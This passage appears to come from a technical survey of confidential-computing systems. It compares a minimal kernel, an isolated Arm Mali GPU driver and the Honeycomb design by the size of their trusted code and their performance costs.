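Kuvaiskii and colleagues wrote a small kernel to replace Linux inside a confidential virtual machine. It has about 57,000 lines of code and 177 places where it reads untrusted input, and it leaves jobs such as networking and file storage to the host. It doesn't support GPUs, so it can't run a large model on one. It might suit a separate machine that handles keys, although programs that use the network or disk heavily can run at as little as 6 percent of their normal speed.

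Metzger and colleagues limited the damage a driver flaw can do without removing much code. They moved the driver for an Arm Mali GPU out of the kernel and into an ordinary process, but kept control of the GPU's page tables in a small kernel component, so an attacker who takes over the driver can't give a program access to someone else's GPU memory. Computing jobs ran 7.9 percent slower on average, and the worst affected ran 48 percent slower. The system used an experimental Arm computer, and it is unclear how well the approach would work with a much larger data-centre driver.

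#### Honeycomb

Honeycomb, the design by Mai and colleagues, removes both Linux and the GPU driver from the trusted base. It does this with three pieces of software:

1. A validator examines the binary of each GPU program before it runs and tries to show that every memory access stays within the regions the program may use. If it can't show this for some access, the developer has to add a check that runs with the program.
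2. A monitor inside the application's confidential virtual machine encrypts data on its way to the GPU and starts only programs that have passed.
3. A second monitor runs beneath the GPU driver, which has its own virtual machine. It records who owns each page of GPU memory and stops the driver from giving one application's private page to another.

In Honeycomb, Linux and AMD's driver still handle most tasks, but an attacker who controls them can't read the data. Honeycomb's trusted code came to 82,738 lines, including about 51,000 for the Rust runtime, compared with about 1.5 million for Linux and the driver. That is an 18-fold reduction, or about 23-fold counting ROCm, which Honeycomb also removes from the trusted base.

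The validator works well for language models because they spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which accesses memory in regular patterns. A small GPT model with 124 million weights trained at normal speed, and the language model BERT ran 2 percent slower. An image-processing program ran 27 percent slower. Adapting PyTorch to use validated programs was harder than validating them.

The prototype ran on a consumer GPU, and Mai and colleagues hadn't yet turned on AMD's memory encryption for the virtual machine that contained it. Their line count also leaves out the CPU and GPU firmware, which Honeycomb still has to trust. If GSP-RM has about a million lines, the same approach on an Nvidia GPU would cut the total, including that firmware, from about 2.5 million lines to 1.1 million, a factor of only 2.3, and nearly all the remaining code would be closed firmware.
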